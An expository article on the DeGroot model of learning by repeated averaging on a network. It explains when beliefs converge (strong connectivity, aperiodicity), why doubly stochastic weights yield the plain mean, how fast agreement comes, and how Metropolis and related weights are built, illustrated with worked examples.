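# Learning the truth by averaging beliefs on a network: the role of connectivity, aperiodicity and doubly stochastic weights

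## What does it mean for a network to learn by averaging?

DeGroot learning is a mathematical model of how a group forms a shared estimate when each member can talk to only some of the others. The members, or agents, may be people, sensors or computer processors. Each agent starts with a belief about some unknown quantity, and in every round it replaces that belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears and, usually, its own. Economists use the model to study how opinions spread, and engineers use nearly the same one to get scattered machines to agree on a single number. Two recurring questions, which people often confuse, are whether the agents will end up agreeing and whether what they agree on will be true.

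Suppose three people want to know the depth of a lake that is 21 metres deep. Each drops a weighted line once from a rocking boat, and they measure 30, 18 and 12 metres. Each reading is a private noisy signal, meaning the true value plus a random error that is zero on average. Nobody knows whose reading is best. If someone collected all three, the natural estimate would be their mean, 20 metres. But nobody does, and each person can compare readings only with the people they talk to.

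### DeGroot's rule

The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the model its standard form in 1974. Write $x_i(t)$ for agent *i*'s belief after *t* rounds and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j*. Stack the beliefs in a column $x$ and set out the weights in a table $W$, the weight matrix. One round of averaging is then

$$x(t+1) = W x(t),$$

and because the weights never change, *t* rounds amount to $x(t) = W^t x(0)$.

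Row *i* of $W$ holds the weights that agent *i* uses, so a row shows whom an agent listens to and a column shows who listens to that agent. Golub and Jackson (2007) use the same layout in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, but call the matrix $T$. Some engineering papers use the transpose, which swaps rows and columns, so their conditions on rows become conditions on columns here.

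For the lake, take the three-agent matrix that Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through for students at MIT:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/4 & 3/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Agent 1 weights all three beliefs equally, so it moves from 30 to (30 + 18 + 12)/3 = 20. Agent 2 gives half its weight to itself and half to agent 1, so it moves from 18 to 24. Agent 3 gives three quarters of its weight to itself and a quarter to agent 2, so it moves from 12 to 13.5. A second round gives about 19.2, 22 and 16.1. The gap between the highest and lowest belief shrinks from 18 metres to 10.5 and then to about 6. If the agents keep averaging this way, their beliefs all converge to 210/11, or about 19.1.

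That figure is a weighted mean of the readings, in which agent 1's reading counts for 3/11 and each of the others for 4/11. These shares make up the influence vector, which depends only on $W$. The figure differs from both the simple mean of the readings and the depth of the lake.

Averaging has a good justification in the first round. If errors follow a normal distribution and agent *i* weights each reading in proportion to its precision (one over the variance of its error), then the weighted average is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone with no other information. This justification fails in the second round. Agent 2 now reports 24, an average that gives half its weight to agent 1's own reading of 30. A careful reasoner would discount the repeated information, but a DeGroot agent follows the simpler rule of applying the same weights as before, and so counts the 30 again. This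 is why Golub and Jackson's title includes the word "naïve".

### Properties of the weights and links

The rule is averaging only if $W$ is **row-stochastic**, meaning that no weight is negative and each row sums to 1. Each new belief then lies between the lowest and highest beliefs the agent heard, so the highest belief in the group never rises and the lowest never falls, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) point out in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*. If the initial beliefs had been 30, 26 and 24, no choice of weights would have brought anyone to 21.

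A matrix is **doubly stochastic** if its columns sum to 1 as well, so that each agent receives as much total weight as it gives. The lake matrix is not, since its columns sum to 5/6, 13/12 and 13/12. With two agents the condition comes down to each giving the other the same weight. With three, picture a line with agent 3 in the middle, hearing both ends, while agents 1 and 2 at the ends hear only the middle, and compare two ways of setting the weights:

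$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 0 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the left-hand matrix, everyone splits attention equally among the people they hear, including themselves. The third column, which belongs to the middle agent, still sums to 4/3, and that agent ends up with 3/7 of the influence. The right-hand matrix has the same links but is doubly stochastic, so each opening belief counts for a third. Double stochasticity therefore depends on the sizes of the weights, while the remaining properties depend only on which weights are above zero.

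A network is **strongly connected**, or irreducible, if a directed path of influence runs from every agent to every other. It is **fully connected** if every agent hears every other directly. In ordinary speech "connected" can mean either, and the difference is large. Take three agents in a ring, where agent 1 hears agent 2, agent 2 hears agent 3 and agent 3 hears agent 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

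Agent 1 never hears agent 3. Even so, agent 3's reading shapes agent 2's belief in the first round and agent 1's in the second, so the ring is strongly connected without being fully connected. Scale this up to a thousand agents and the ring needs 1,000 one-way links between agents, against 999,000 for full connection. The price is delay, because in the large ring a reading can take 999 rounds to reach the last agent. Eventual agreement does not require full connection. A network that fails even the weaker test is the one-way pair, in which agent 1 listens to agent 2 and agent 2 listens to nobody else:

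$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

**Aperiodicity** is about timing. A cycle is a route along the links that returns to its starting agent, and its length is the number of steps. A network is aperiodic if the lengths of its cycles have no common divisor above 1. The standard failure is a pair of agents who each adopt the other's belief outright:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

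If two agents copy each other's beliefs and start at 30 and 18, they swap values every round and never agree, even though the pair is fully connected and its matrix is doubly stochastic. With three or more agents, full connection rules this out because there are cycles of both length 2 and length 3. Golub and Jackson show that a small change to a network can stop the oscillation. In their example, agent 1 splits its weight between agents 2 and 3, who both copy agent 1, so all cycles have even length and beliefs oscillate. If agent 3 copies agent 2 instead, the network has a cycle of length 3 as well as one of length 2, and beliefs converge even though no agent gives itself any weight.

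A strongly connected network is aperiodic if even one agent puts some weight on its own belief, since that creates a cycle of length 1. Most people give their own opinion some weight, so networks of people are usually aperiodic, but networks of machines that update simultaneously might not be. A network that is both strongly connected and aperiodic is **primitive**, and its agents reach agreement from any starting beliefs.

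### Where the model came from

The averaging model was developed mostly to study social influence and agreement, rather than whether groups learn the truth. John French, a social psychologist, published the first version in 1956, with each agent taking the plain mean of its own opinion and the opinions shown to it. Proskurnikov and Tempo stress that his aim was to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to move the group's opinion. French stated conditions for unanimity without proving them, and the mathematician Frank Harary corrected and proved them. DeGroot wanted a single probability distribution to represent a panel of experts, each with their own distribution over the outcomes of some experiment. Earlier proposals had found one by solving an optimisation problem modelled on racetrack betting. DeGroot instead used repeated averaging under any row-stochastic weights, which needs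 no central coordinator. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) describe the approach as a theory that social psychologists and mathematicians had been developing since the 1950s. By then, researchers were using it to explain both consensus and stable patterns of disagreement.

Engineers came to averaging separately, through research on computers that share a task without a common clock. John Tsitsiklis's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Problems in decentralized decision making and computation* (1985), belongs to this research. In the model of Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986), several processors try to minimise the same cost function. Each one sends out its current answer now and then, and updates it by taking a weighted average with the answers it receives. Messages may arrive late, and some processors may be slower than others. If all of them stop computing but keep exchanging and averaging their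 answers, the answers converge to a common value. The averaging step on its own became known as the agreement algorithm.

### Agreement and truth

**Consensus** means that all beliefs converge to the same value, whether or not that value is correct. Suppose everyone at the lake copies agent 1, so that every row of $W$ is (1, 0, 0). After one round all three believe 30 metres, which is nine metres out, and further rounds won't change their beliefs. If every weight is instead 1/3, all three believe 20 metres after one round. Both groups agree equally fast, so you can't judge a group's accuracy by how quickly it agrees.

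The gap widens as the group grows. If each reading has a standard deviation of 6 metres, a group that copies one member has an error of that size, however many members it has. A group of a hundred that weights everyone equally has an error of 0.6 metres.

The engineers Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis make a related distinction in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*. They treat consensus as the problem of reaching some common value, and averaging as the harder problem of reaching the exact mean of the starting values. The lake group reached consensus at 19.1 metres, but the mean of its three readings was 20. Even a group that reaches the exact mean can be wrong, as it would have been here, since the true figure is 21.

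### Two meanings of success

A group needs more evidence to get from the mean of its readings to the truth. That evidence can come from more agents or more time, and researchers have defined success separately for each case.

Golub and Jackson take the first route. Each agent receives one signal at the start and no evidence afterwards. The signals are independent, with the truth as their mean, and their variances stay above a fixed floor so that no agent is almost perfectly informed. Averaging runs until beliefs settle in a network of *n* agents, and then *n* grows to infinity. The order of these two limits matters. A sequence of networks has **wisdom** if the largest error among the settled beliefs converges in probability to zero, which means that for any given margin, the chance that some agent is off by more than that goes to zero as *n* grows. Wisdom is a property of a sequence of ever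 larger networks, so a single committee of fifty cannot be called wise or unwise in this sense.

The second definition applies to a fixed group, however small. In *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012), every agent receives a new private signal in every period. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world. Each agent applies Bayes' rule to its new signal, then averages the result with the beliefs its neighbours held in the previous period. **Asymptotic learning** occurs when every agent's probability for the true state converges to 1. If signals stop being informative after the start, the rule reduces to DeGroot's.

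A condition that secures one kind of success need not secure the other, because influence has different effects in the two settings. In the growing crowd, an agent with a large share of the final consensus keeps the crowd from the truth, because the agent's single error enters the consensus at that share and no later evidence arrives to dilute it. In the fixed group, new signals keep arriving, so a bad early reading from a powerful agent misleads everyone only until later evidence outweighs it. Jadbabaie and colleagues find that their groups learn even when the most persuasive agents are the worst informed, provided the network is strongly connected, every agent gives its own evidence some weight, at least one agent initially thinks the truth possible, and, for each false state, some agent's signals can expose it.

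Strong connection, by contrast, matters more in a fixed group than in a large crowd. If a large, evenly weighted crowd gains one person who listens to everybody but whom nobody listens to, the network is no longer strongly connected. The crowd is still as wise as before, because it misses only one reading out of thousands. In a fixed group, an ignored person may hold the only evidence that separates the truth from a falsehood, in which case the others never learn the truth.

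Jadbabaie and colleagues give an example with the one-way pair in which even the informed agent fails to learn the truth. Agent 1's signals reveal the true state, so on its own it would know the answer after one observation. Agent 2's signals are uninformative and it hears nobody else, so it always keeps its initial belief, say a probability of one half on the false state. In each period, agent 1's own evidence drives its probability for that state to zero, but it then averages in agent 2's belief with weight 0.2, so its probability stays at 0.1.

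## When does repeated averaging end in agreement, and why does aperiodicity matter?

People who each start with one reading can agree on a good estimate only if repeated averaging brings their beliefs to a common value. For strongly connected networks, there is an exact condition for when this happens.

If $W$ is row-stochastic and strongly connected, beliefs converge from every starting point if and only if $W$ is aperiodic. When $W$ is aperiodic, every agent ends at the same value, $s\,x(0)$, where $s$ is the influence vector.

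Golub and Jackson take the result from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's 1960 textbook on Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states with fixed probabilities. The matrix of these probabilities is also row-stochastic, so the same algebra applies to the DeGroot model, even though nothing in that model is random after the initial readings. The phrase "from every starting point" is needed because agents who already agree will keep agreeing under any weights.

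### Why the gap closes

Golub and Jackson sketch an argument that as long as a strongly connected group disagrees, some agent with the lowest belief listens to someone with a higher one, and some agent with the highest belief listens to someone with a lower one, so the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs decays. The sketch is right for aperiodic networks, but it doesn't show where aperiodicity is needed. The two agents who copy each other also fit the description, but the gap between their beliefs never shrinks.

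What closes the gap is overlap, meaning that two agents listen to some of the same people. For agents *i* and *j*, add up the weight they have in common:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_h \min(w_{ih}, w_{jh}).$$

This shared part contributes the same amount to both new beliefs, so they can differ only through the remaining $1 - c_{ij}$ of the weight. Even if one agent puts that remainder on the highest belief in the group and the other puts it on the lowest, their new beliefs differ by at most $1 - c_{ij}$ times the old gap. In the lake matrix, agents 2 and 3 overlap least. The only agent they both listen to is agent 2, with weights 1/2 and 1/4, so they share 1/4, and each round shrinks the gap to at most three quarters of its size. Starting from 18 metres, the gap after one round can be at most 13.5, and it was in fact 10.5. For the copying pair the overlap is zero, so the bound doesn't show that the gap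 shrinks.

Many networks have pairs of agents with no overlap in a single round, and for these networks the argument needs aperiodicity. Agent *i*'s belief after *k* rounds depends on agent *h*'s opening belief exactly when the network has a route of *k* steps from *i* to *h*, where each step goes from a listener to someone it listens to. In a strongly connected network, routes can be lengthened by adding cycles. If the cycle lengths have no common divisor greater than 1, these routes can take every length from some point on, much as coins worth 2 and 3 can make any sum from 2 upwards. So there is some *k* at which every agent's belief depends on every agent's opening belief, which means that $W^k$ has no zeros. If its smallest entry is $m$, any two agents overlap by at least $nm$ over those *k* rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest beliefs then shrinks by at least a fixed factor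 every *k* rounds and goes to zero. Since the highest belief never rises and the lowest never falls, both converge to the same value.

Bullo (2022), in *Lectures on Network Systems*, reports Helmut Wielandt's 1950 result that it can take as many as $(n-1)^2 + 1$ rounds before the power of a primitive matrix has no zeros. If every agent also gives itself some weight, $n - 1$ rounds are enough.

### Two networks that differ by one link

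Golub and Jackson's three-agent example shows a group taking the longest route to agreement. Agent 1 splits its weight between the other two, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If these agents start with the lake readings of 30, 18 and 12, they hold 15, 30 and 18 after one round and 24, 15 and 30 after two. The gap between the highest and lowest beliefs is 15 after both rounds because agent 2 and then agent 3 copied the reading of 30 unchanged. The gap then falls to 9, then to 4.5, and tends to zero. $W^4$ still has one zero, because agent 3's belief contains none of its own opening reading. $W^5$ has none, so it takes five rounds for every belief to include every opening reading, which is Wielandt's maximum for three agents.

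The influences are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so the group agrees on 21.6 metres. They can be checked with the condition $sW = s$. Only agent 2 listens to agent 1, and agent 2 listens to nobody else, so their influences are equal. Only agent 1 listens to agent 3, with weight 1/2, so agent 3 has half of agent 1's influence.

In the oscillating version, agent 3 copies agent 1 instead. The beliefs go from (30, 18, 12) to (15, 30, 30), then to (30, 15, 15), and keep alternating between the last two forever. Because every cycle has even length, the agents split into two groups, {1} and {2, 3}, and each group listens only to the other.

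The same thing happens in any strongly connected network whose cycle lengths share a divisor *d* above 1. The agents fall into *d* groups arranged in a circle, and each group listens only to the next. If one group starts at 1 and everyone else at 0, the 1s move to a different group each round and never settle. This proves the other half of the theorem.

The two copying agents reach agreement if they keep some weight on their own beliefs. If each keeps a tenth, 30 and 18 become 19.2 and 28.8 after one round. The higher value still alternates between them, but the gap shrinks by a fifth each round and both converge to 24. They also reach agreement if only agent 1 keeps a tenth. The gap then shrinks by a tenth per round, and agent 1 has slightly more influence on the final value than agent 2 (10/19 against 9/19). Oscillation does less harm when evidence keeps arriving. *Performance Evaluation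 of Social Learning* (Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues, 2026) cites a learning result for that setting that requires only a strongly connected network.

### What doubly stochastic weights leave open

Double stochasticity settles what a group agrees on (the plain mean), provided that it agrees. It does not guarantee that it will. The copying pair is doubly stochastic, and its beliefs never converge. The identity matrix, in which each agent listens only to itself, fails for a different reason:

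$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Beliefs can converge without reaching consensus. The identity matrix is aperiodic, and beliefs under it converge immediately because they never change. But the agents have no links to one another, so an agent who starts at 30 and another who starts at 18 keep those beliefs.

A group can reach consensus without being strongly connected. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) states that a network with fixed weights reaches consensus if and only if it contains exactly one strongly connected group that listens to nobody outside itself, and that group is aperiodic. The group can be a single agent. So the one-way pair, in which agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.2 and agent 2 listens only to itself, reaches consensus on agent 2's initial belief.

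This middle case cannot arise with doubly stochastic weights, because such a network is strongly connected if it is connected when you ignore the directions of its links. For any agent *i*, let *R* be the set containing *i* and everyone whose belief reaches *i*, directly or through others. Members of *R* listen only to members of *R*, because anyone they listen to also belongs to *R*. Each row of weights sums to 1, so if *R* has *m* members, they give a total weight of *m* to one another. Each column also sums to 1, so the members of *R* receive a total weight of exactly *m*, all of it from inside *R*. Nobody outside *R* can therefore be listening to anyone in it. Since no link crosses the boundary of *R* in either direction, *R* contains everyone if the network is connected. This holds for every *i*, so everyone's belief reaches everyone.

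The one-way pair fails the column test, as it must, with column sums of 0.8 and 1.2. Doubly stochastic weights don't guarantee aperiodicity, so anyone who uses them has to assume it or build it in. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019) take a connected network with two-way links, note that it is therefore strongly connected, and assume aperiodicity separately.

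### How fast the group agrees

Golub and Jackson point out that the eventual consensus matters little if the unknown quantity changes faster than the group can agree. The gap argument gives a guaranteed rate of convergence, but it is often pessimistic. The eigenvalues of $W$ give a sharper one. An eigenvector of $W$ is a pattern of beliefs that a round of averaging only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue.

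Because each row of $W$ sums to 1, the all-ones vector, which represents agreement, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and no eigenvalue is larger than 1 in magnitude. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem for nonnegative matrices, if the network is strongly connected, the eigenvalue 1 occurs only once and the corresponding influence vector $s$ has no zeros. The theorem also implies that if the network is aperiodic as well, every other eigenvalue is strictly smaller than 1 in magnitude. Any starting beliefs split into an agreed part, $s\,x(0)$ for everyone, and a remainder associated with the other eigenvalues. Repeated averaging then preserves the agreed part and shrinks the remainder to zero, so every row of $W^t$ converges to $s$.

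The copying pair's matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the disagreement flips sign every round and never shrinks. The identity matrix has the eigenvalue 1 twice, so disagreement under it never changes.

In a primitive network, the second-largest eigenvalue magnitude, $|\lambda_2|$, sets the long-run speed. Scala and colleagues use the standard bound, in which each entry of $W^t$ approaches its limit at least as fast as a constant times $\lambda^t$, for any $\lambda$ between $|\lambda_2|$ and 1. The lake matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and 1/12, so in the long run its disagreement halves each round. In general, cutting disagreement tenfold takes about

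$$\frac{\ln 10}{-\ln |\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, which is 3.3 for the lake.

Sparse networks can be much slower. If each agent in a ring puts a third of its weight on itself and a third on each of its two neighbours, Bullo's formula for rings gives $\lambda_2 = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2\pi/n)$. With 10 agents, $\lambda_2$ is 0.873 and cutting disagreement tenfold takes 17 rounds. With 100 agents, it is 0.9987 and the same cut takes about 1,750 rounds. The gap between $\lambda_2$ and 1 shrinks with the square of the group's size, so ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as many rounds. In a complete graph with equal weights, $\lambda_2$ is 0 and everybody agrees after one round at any group size. With 100 agents, this requires 9,900 one-way links instead of the ring's 200.

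Agreement can still be slow when every agent hears every other directly, though. Suppose 100 agents form two halves, and each agent spreads 99% of its weight evenly over its own half and 1% evenly over the other. The weights are doubly stochastic, and each half agrees internally after one round. But the difference between the halves shrinks by a factor of only $\lambda_2 = 0.98$ each round, so it takes 114 rounds to fall tenfold. According to Golub and Jackson, the common thread in research on convergence times is that insular or divided societies agree slowly and cohesive ones quickly.

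$|\lambda_2|$ describes the long run, and the first rounds can look different when weights are lopsided. In one of Bullo's examples, each agent spreads half its weight evenly over the whole group and gives the other half to one of two leaders, with half the group following each. If the leaders start at 1 and −1 and everyone else starts at 0, then after one round half the group is at 1/2 and the other half at −1/2. The gap between the extremes has halved, but the disagreement has spread from the two leaders to the whole group. In a large group, the usual sum-of-squares measure of disagreement has therefore grown a lot.

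Secondly, agents on a slow network can agree faster if they have some memory. Bullo analyses a rule for symmetric weights in which each agent overshoots the new average by subtracting a fraction of the belief it held one round earlier. With the best choice of fraction, the ring of 100 needs about 45 rounds for a tenfold cut instead of 1,750, but choosing that fraction requires knowing $|\lambda_2|$.

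### Fast agreement and true agreement

A group that copies one member agrees as fast as a group that weights everyone equally, so fast agreement doesn't imply accuracy. Golub and Jackson add two slow groups to this comparison, which show that slow agreement doesn't imply accuracy either. The table gives figures for all four groups, each with 100 agents. The errors in their readings have a standard deviation of 6 metres.

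| How each agent sets its weights | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold | Typical error of the consensus | Wise as the group grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on everyone | 1 | 0.6 m | Yes |
| All weight on agent 1 | 1 | 6 m | No |
| 99% on itself, 1% spread equally over the group | 229 | 0.6 m | Yes |
| 99% on itself, 1% on agent 1 | 229 | 6 m | No |

The last two societies are the first two with self-weight added, which explains the pattern. If everyone keeps 99% of their weight and applies the old weights $W$ to the remaining 1%, the new matrix is $0.99I + 0.01W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Any $s$ with $sW = s$ satisfies the same equation for the new matrix, so nobody's influence changes and the group agrees on the same value as before. But each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $0.99 + 0.01\lambda$, which moves every eigenvalue other than 1 closer to 1. Adding self-weight can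 therefore change the speed of agreement, which depends on these other eigenvalues, without changing its accuracy, which depends on the influence vector.

Golub and Jackson prove that replacing each network's matrix with one of its powers, which combines several rounds of averaging into one, does not change whether a growing society is wise.

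## Why do doubly stochastic weights give the plain average, and how can they be built?

An agent's influence depends on who listens to it, how much, and how influential those listeners are. Writing this as an equation shows which weights give every agent the same influence, so that the group agrees on the plain average of its readings.

### From weights to influence

In a primitive network the final value is a fixed mixture of the opening beliefs, $s\,x(0)$. Let the group average once, and treat the result, $Wx(0)$, as a new set of opening beliefs. Carrying on from there is the same process with one round already done, so it ends at the same value. That makes $s\,x(0)$ equal to $s\,Wx(0)$ for every possible $x(0)$, which forces

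$$sW = s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_j = \sum_i s_i w_{ij}.$$

Agent *j*'s influence is the sum, over the agents who listen to *j*, of each agent's influence times the weight it puts on *j*. Golub and Jackson, who derive this equation, point out that people are therefore influential when other influential people trust them. Google's PageRank scores web pages using a version of the same equation, with links between pages in place of trust.

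In general, finding $s$ means solving *n* equations at once, but there is a shortcut if all links run both ways and every agent uses equal-neighbour weights, splitting its attention evenly among itself and its neighbours. An agent's influence is then proportional to the number of agents it hears, counting itself. We can check this by setting $s_i$ equal to that number, $d_i$. Each listener *i* contributes $d_i \times 1/d_i = 1$ to agent *j*, and *j* has $d_j$ listeners, so the total is $d_j$, as the equation requires. Golub and Jackson credit the formula to *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, by the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003).

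### Equal influence and a mean that never moves

Suppose the columns of $W$ sum to 1. If every influence is $1/n$, the right-hand side of the equation for agent *j* is $1/n$ times the sum of column *j*. That sum is 1, so the right-hand side is $1/n$ and equal influences satisfy the equation. A primitive matrix has only one influence vector, so every agent's influence must be $1/n$. Conversely, if every influence is $1/n$, the equation holds only if each column sums to 1. A primitive group therefore agrees on the plain average of its initial beliefs exactly when its weights are doubly stochastic.

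Doubly stochastic weights also preserve the mean at every step. In the total of everyone's beliefs after one round, each old belief $x_j$ is multiplied by the sum of column *j*. If every column sums to 1, the total doesn't change, and neither does the mean. Other weights preserve an unequally weighted mean instead, because $s\,x(t+1) = sWx(t) = s\,x(t)$ whatever $W$ is.

Some tasks require the total to stay fixed. *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights* (Xiao, Boyd and Lall) gives the example of load balancing, in which parallel computers pass work to one another until each has the same amount. Conserving the total also lets a group change its links midway without changing its answer. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) assumes doubly stochastic weights for five language-model agents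 that all talk to each other while they disagree strongly, then switch to a ring with fewer links once they are close. The switch does not change their average belief.

### A star of four

Four people each weigh the same canoe on a rocking dock. One of them, the hub, talks to the other three, the leaves, who talk only to the hub. The hub reads 62 kg and the leaves read 46, 50 and 42 kg, so the mean is 50 kg. The matrix on the left uses equal-neighbour weights, and the one on the right uses doubly stochastic weights on the same links. The hub comes first in both.

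$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 0 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 0 & 0 & 3/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, the hub hears four agents, counting itself, and each leaf hears two. The shortcut gives influences of 4/10 for the hub and 2/10 for each leaf, so the group should agree on 0.4 × 62 + 0.2 × (46 + 50 + 42) = 52.4. It does:

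| Round | Equal-neighbour: hub; leaves | Mean | Doubly stochastic: hub; leaves | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62; 46, 50, 42 | 50 | 62; 46, 50, 42 | 50 |
| 1 | 50; 54, 56, 52 | 53 | 50; 50, 53, 47 | 50 |
| 2 | 53; 52, 53, 51 | 52.25 | 50; 50, 52.25, 47.75 | 50 |
| Limit | 52.4 | 52.4 | 50 | 50 |

Under equal-neighbour weights, each of the three leaves gives the hub's high reading a weight of one half in the first round, which raises the mean by 3 kg. The hub moves to 50 in the same round, but the leaves have already averaged in its original 62. As more leaves are added, the hub's influence falls only towards a third, so a growing star is never wise.

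The doubly stochastic weights are more accurate but slower to converge. Any two leaves listen to the same hub, so each round multiplies the difference between their beliefs by the weight a leaf keeps on its own belief. This weight is also the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right. Cutting disagreement tenfold takes 3.3 rounds on the left and 8 on the right.

On a connected network, equal-neighbour weights are doubly stochastic only if every agent has the same number of neighbours. This condition is easy to overlook. Yu, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Theory of Decentralized Robust Kernel-Based Learning*, assume a doubly stochastic matrix for their network of computers and list equal-neighbour weights as a simple way to get one.

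### What unequal influence costs

The consensus on 52.4 is a worse estimate than 50 only on average, and how much worse depends on the errors. If the readings have independent errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the consensus is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The sum of squared influences equals $1/n + \sum_i (s_i - 1/n)^2$, so it is smallest when all influences are equal. For the star, it is 0.25 with equal influences and 0.28 with the lopsided ones. If a typical reading is off by 8 kg, a typical consensus is off by 4.0 kg with equal influences and 4.2 kg with lopsided ones. The lopsided weights are therefore only slightly less accurate, and the group agrees more than twice as fast with them.

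The hub's extra influence can improve the consensus if the hub has a more accurate scale. When agent *i* has influence $s_i$ and error variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the consensus is $\sum_i s_i^2 \sigma_i^2$, the formula in Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*. Moving a small amount of influence from agent *i* to agent *j* changes this variance in proportion to $s_j\sigma_j^2 - s_i\sigma_i^2$. At the best allocation no such move can reduce the variance, so $s_i\sigma_i^2$ must be the same for everyone, which means that influence is proportional to precision, $1/\sigma_i^2$. If the hub's error variance is half that of each leaf, the best influences are 0.4 for the hub and 0.2 for each of the three leaves, which are the influences that equal-neighbour weights produce. The consensus then has a variance of 0.20 times a leaf's, against 0.22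 for the plain mean.

The plain average can also fall short of the best estimate when the readings are not independent. If two of the leaves read the same dial, their errors are identical, and the group of four has only three separate readings. The best estimate then gives the pair a combined influence of one third, whereas the plain average gives them half. Equal influence is still best if every pair of errors is correlated to the same degree, but that is a special case. Doubly stochastic weights therefore give the best estimate when readings are independent and equally precise, but in general they guarantee only the plain average.

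Buechel and colleagues trace the comparison between influence and precision back to DeMarzo and colleagues, who assume that people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. Under this assumption, people's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. DeMarzo and colleagues also proved that a fixed group combines its information optimally only under a condition that Golub and Jackson call a "knife-edge restriction on the weights". The influences have to match the precisions exactly, and almost any small change to one person's weights breaks the match.

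People who judge each other's accuracy perfectly can still fail to reach the best estimate. Suppose links run both ways and everyone weights each person they hear in proportion to that person's true precision. An agent's influence is then proportional to its own precision times the total precision of everyone it hears. The best estimate requires influence proportional to precision alone, which happens only if everyone hears the same total. In the left-hand star, where all four readings are equally good, the agents use the weights that Bayes' rule recommends for the first round, yet the hub ends up with 0.4 of the influence instead of 0.25. Golub and Jackson show that large groups can come arbitrarily close to the truth without optimal influence.

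Buechel and colleagues keep the network fixed and change what people say. In their model, an agent who likes to conform states a view somewhere between its own belief and what others are saying, and the more it conforms, the less influence it has. Suppose the hub always states a figure halfway between its own belief and the leaves' average. In the first round it says 54 instead of 62, the leaves move to 50, 52 and 48, and the mean stays at 50. All four influences are now 0.25, and differences between leaves still halve every round. Beliefs converge faster than with the doubly stochastic matrix on the right because the hub's statement reflects the leaves' current beliefs, so each leaf is influenced by the others within a single round.

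### Building the weights when links run both ways

If two linked agents always give each other the same weight, every column of $W$ equals the corresponding row. So we can build doubly stochastic weights by picking one weight for each link and letting every agent give itself whatever weight is left. The rows then sum to 1, and so do the columns. The known methods differ in how they pick the link weights.

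The **maximum-degree** rule gives every link the weight $1/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, not counting itself. Agents with $d_{\max}$ neighbours keep no weight for themselves, and all others keep some. Xiao and Boyd (2004) note in *Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging* that this rule guarantees convergence unless the network is bipartite, meaning that the agents split into two groups with links only between them. The rule still converges on some bipartite networks, including the star, but it fails on a pair of agents, because their link gets weight 1 and they copy each other's beliefs forever. Using $1/(1 + d_{\max})$ instead avoids this, because every agent then keeps some weight. With either choice, every agent has to know $d_{\max}$, which depends on the whole network.

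**Metropolis weights** need only local facts. Xiao, Boyd and Lall adapt them from the Metropolis algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simulating random processes. First, each agent counts its neighbours. Then it sends the count to all of them. Two linked agents with $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours now both know both counts, so they can each work out the same weight for their link,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)}.$$

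Finally, each agent keeps the remainder. Each of its $d_i$ links has weight at most $1/(1+d_i)$, so it keeps at least $1/(1+d_i)$, which makes any connected network aperiodic. In the star, every link touches the hub, which has three neighbours, so every link gets weight 1/4, as in the right-hand matrix above. The rule uses the larger of the two neighbour counts because the agent with more neighbours could otherwise give away more than its whole weight.

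Xiao and Boyd also look for the fastest weights on a given network. They show that repeated averaging reaches the exact mean if and only if the rows and columns sum to 1 and every eigenvalue except a single 1 is smaller than 1 in magnitude. The weights can be negative. If linked agents must give each other equal weight, finding the fastest weights is a convex problem, so a computer can find the true optimum. Without that restriction the problem is much harder, though in their experience asymmetric weights rarely improve the shrinkage in a single round by much.

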